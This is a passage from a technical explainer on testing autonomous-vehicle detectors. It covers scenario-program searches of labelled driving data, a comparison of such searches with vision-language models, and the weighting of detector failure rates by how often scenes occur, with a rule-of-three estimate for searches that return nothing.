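| Four vehicles on a two-lane road, two in each direction | 2 | 2 |
| Car cutting in from the lane to the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm found every photograph that all three people had chosen, plus 20 more. Twelve of the extra photographs were correct matches that the people had missed. The other eight, all in the first scenario, were false matches caused by wrong labels. For example, one pedestrian was labelled as being in the intersection but was standing on the pavement in the photograph. In total, 61 of the algorithm's 69 matches were correct. The people's counts are somewhat low because one person's oversight was enough to exclude a photograph.

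The algorithm's five searches took between 7 and 40 minutes each, so at least 68 minutes in total. A person needed about an hour for all five. The algorithm saved labour and found more matches, but it was not faster.

The algorithm would also be much slower on busy streets, because its run time grew exponentially with the number of objects. The researchers had removed all photographs with more than four objects to make the task manageable for people. This also removed the crowded scenes in which cars most often hide one another. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, report an average of 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians at each labelled moment, counted across six cameras. With 20 vehicles, a program with three cars besides the camera car has 20 × 19 × 18, or 6,840, possible assignments, though the algorithm skips many of them.

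Kim and colleagues tested only the search and did not run a detector on the matches, so their results do not show whether any simulated failure recurs on real photographs. Checking this would also require a comparison group of similar photographs that do not match the scenario. If a detector misses a car in 20 percent of the matches and 19 percent of the comparison photographs, the scenario probably isn't what makes the photographs hard.

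### Searching video

Some scenarios can't be recognised from one photograph. In *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs*, Kim, Shanker and colleagues (2025) extended the search to video. One of their programs describes a car that follows its lane until it comes within a certain distance of a stationary car, then changes lane. The program draws this distance at random between 1 and 15 metres.

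The algorithm turns each road user's behaviour into a state machine, a set of states with conditions for moving between them. Here the states are "follow lane" and "change lane", and the condition is the distance to the stationary car. At 20 metres, the moving car can only be following its lane. At 10 metres, it could be doing either, because the random distance might be more or less than 10 metres.

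At each time step, the algorithm keeps the states that are possible under the program and agree with the labelled behaviour. If no state remains for one of the objects, that stretch of video does not match, and the algorithm tries another stretch or another assignment of objects. The tester sets the minimum length of a match. If it is too short, the search returns many videos that resemble the scenario only briefly.

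The researchers compared this search with two commercial vision-language models on 20 nuScenes videos, five for each scenario. The table shows how many videos each method judged correctly.

| Scenario | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4o | Query algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car changes lane to avoid a stationary car | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Car waits for another car, then turns left | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Car comes up behind a pedestrian in its lane | 3 | 4 | 5 |
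| Car gives way, then turns right | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| All 20 videos | 9 (45%) | 12 (60%) | 16 (80%) |
| Average run time | 6.33 s | 41.19 s | 0.06 s |

With only 20 videos, a lead of four over GPT-4o could easily be due to chance. The language models also had a harder task: they received images instead of finished labels, and had to identify the objects involved as well as give the right verdict. Both models date from 2024, so current ones may do better. The difference in speed is convincingly large, but it depends on someone having made the labels beforehand.

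The algorithm's errors came from those labels, which a neural network had assigned to each vehicle's behaviour. In one video, the network changed a car's label from turning left to turning right in the middle of a left turn. Run time grew roughly linearly with video length but exponentially with the number of objects, and searches with eight objects hit the 10-second limit. This study also tested only the search, not whether detector failures recur.

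### Searching with plain language

More recent systems let the tester describe a scene in ordinary words, and a language model writes the search program. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 10,000 such descriptions for 1,000 recordings. The generated programs combine simple functions, such as "turning" or "accelerating", and run on the tracks of vehicles and pedestrians. On a measure that rewards finding the right objects at the right times, the paper's method scored 64.8 out of 100 with hand-labelled tracks and 50.1 with the best automatic ones. Since it fell 35 points short even with correct tracks, many of the errors must come from the programs. One common error was to reverse a relation, for example by looking for a car in front of a bicycle instead of a bicycle in front of a car.

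In *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reduce such errors by running each program on real recordings, then giving the language model a summary of what the program found and having it revise the program. The best score on the same kind of measure in that year's competition was 38.50. Their system was the best at deciding whether a scenario was present at a given moment, with a balanced accuracy of 77.21 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of matching moments the system finds and the share of other moments it rejects, so guessing gives 50 percent.

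That accuracy is still far from reliable for finding a rare scenario. Suppose 100 of 10,000 moments match, and the system correctly classifies about 77 percent of the matching moments and 77 percent of the rest. It returns about 77 correct moments and 2,280 false ones, so a person still has to check the results.

Searching automatic tracks can also leave out some of the failures that someone testing a detector is looking for. The search can't find a car that the tracker missed, and the tracker may miss the same half-hidden cars as the detector. Human labels avoid much of this problem.

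### From failure rates to failures on the road

A confirmed failure matters more if the scene is common. *An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation* (2024) gives two extreme examples. Addressing a failure to detect the vehicle ahead is a priority because cars follow other vehicles all the time, while developers might accept the risk of missing a zebra on a zebra crossing.

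To estimate how often a detector will fail on the road, the tester multiplies each scene type's failure rate by its real frequency and adds the results:

expected failures per hour = sum over scene types of (encounters per hour × share of encounters on which the detector fails)

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) use the same kind of sum for image classifiers in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and weight each cell's error rate by the probability that the next input falls in that cell. The scene types must not overlap, or some failures will count twice.

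The table compares two scene types, using invented numbers.

| In 100,000 hours of driving | Overturned car in the lane | Half-hidden car in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 10 | 2,000,000 |
| Share on which the detector fails | 60% | 0.5% |
| Failures | 6 | 10,000 |
| Share of failures that lead to a crash | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Crashes | 3 | 0.1 |

The detector is 120 times as likely to fail on an overturned car as on a half-hidden one, but half-hidden cars are so much more common that they cause more than 1,600 times as many failures. A tester who wants to reduce the number of missed cars should therefore start with half-hidden cars. A tester who wants to prevent crashes should start with overturned cars, because they are directly in the way, while a half-hidden car in the next lane usually comes into view before it becomes a danger.

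The number of encounters has to come from recordings of real driving in the conditions where the system will operate. In *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) tag activities such as braking or changing lane in recordings, search for the combination of tags that defines a scenario, and count the matches per hour. They also use the counts to decide which scenes are too rare to consider. If cars cut in twice an hour and the limit is one ignored case per 1,000 hours, the tests must cover 99.95 percent of cut-ins.

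The mix of scenes within each type also matters, because a program's failure rate applies only to the mix it generates. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) therefore requires both the frequency of a scenario and the probability of each specific version of it.

A missed car is also less dangerous if another sensor detects it. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. In one simplified example, a camera, a laser scanner and a radar miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect the pedestrian. Their estimated failure probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, so that a sensor with no recorded misses does not count as perfect. The probability that the car fails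 to brake is then about 1 in 90,000. This assumes that the sensors fail independently, and the probability would be higher if, for example, fog affected both the camera and the laser scanner.

Some test programmes do not attempt such a sum. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo does not weight its test scenarios by how often they occur, because they are meant to check that the system can handle a representative range of situations. The system's pass rate on these scenarios is therefore not an estimate of its crash rate.

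### When a search finds nothing

The search for cars cutting in found no match in 700 photographs, but such scenes may still occur. If a scene appears in a share p of all images, the probability of finding none in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided n is more than 30.

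For 700 images, the upper limit is 3/700, or 0.43 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If the images were random moments of driving, cut-ins could still take up about 15 seconds of every hour.

The true limit is higher because the images are not independent. nuScenes consists of 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds, with two labelled moments per second, and neighbouring images look much alike. If each scene were equally likely to supply an image, 700 random images would come from only about 500 different scenes. Counting each scene once raises the limit to 0.6 percent. The error is larger for the whole collection, where treating all 40,000 labelled moments as independent gives a limit of 0.0075 percent and counting each of the 1,000 scenes once gives 0.3 percent. For a condition that lasts a whole drive, such as snow, even 0.3 percent is too low, because the scenes come from just 84 drives.

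The choice of recordings can make the limit meaningless for ordinary roads. Caesar and colleagues chose the nuScenes scenes by hand because they were interesting, favouring dense traffic, rare objects and dangerous situations in Boston and Singapore. Jaywalkers are probably more common in nuScenes than in ordinary driving, while situations that occur mostly on motorways may be missing altogether. The tester can't correct for this by weighting the scenes, since nobody knows how likely each one was to be picked. The *RefAV* benchmark is even less suitable for counting, because Davidson and colleagues deliberately chose 8,000 pairs of recording and description that match and 2,000 that do not.

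A search can also return nothing because the program is too strict, the labels are wrong, or a filter has removed the relevant images. A tester can check for the first two problems by finding one real example by hand and confirming that the query returns it.

For events per hour, the rule becomes 3/T, where T is the number of hours searched. All of nuScenes is about 5.5 hours long, so even if its scenes had not been selected, finding no examples would show only that the event happens less than about once every two hours. To show that drivers meet an overturned car less than once in 10,000 hours, the tester would need 30,000 hours of recordings without one.

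Kim and colleagues suggest using an empty result to decide which scenes to record next. Adding these recordings helps measure the detector's failure rate on the rare scene but makes the collection less suitable for estimating how often the scene occurs. To estimate that, the tester needs separate recordings of ordinary driving, not selected for their content.
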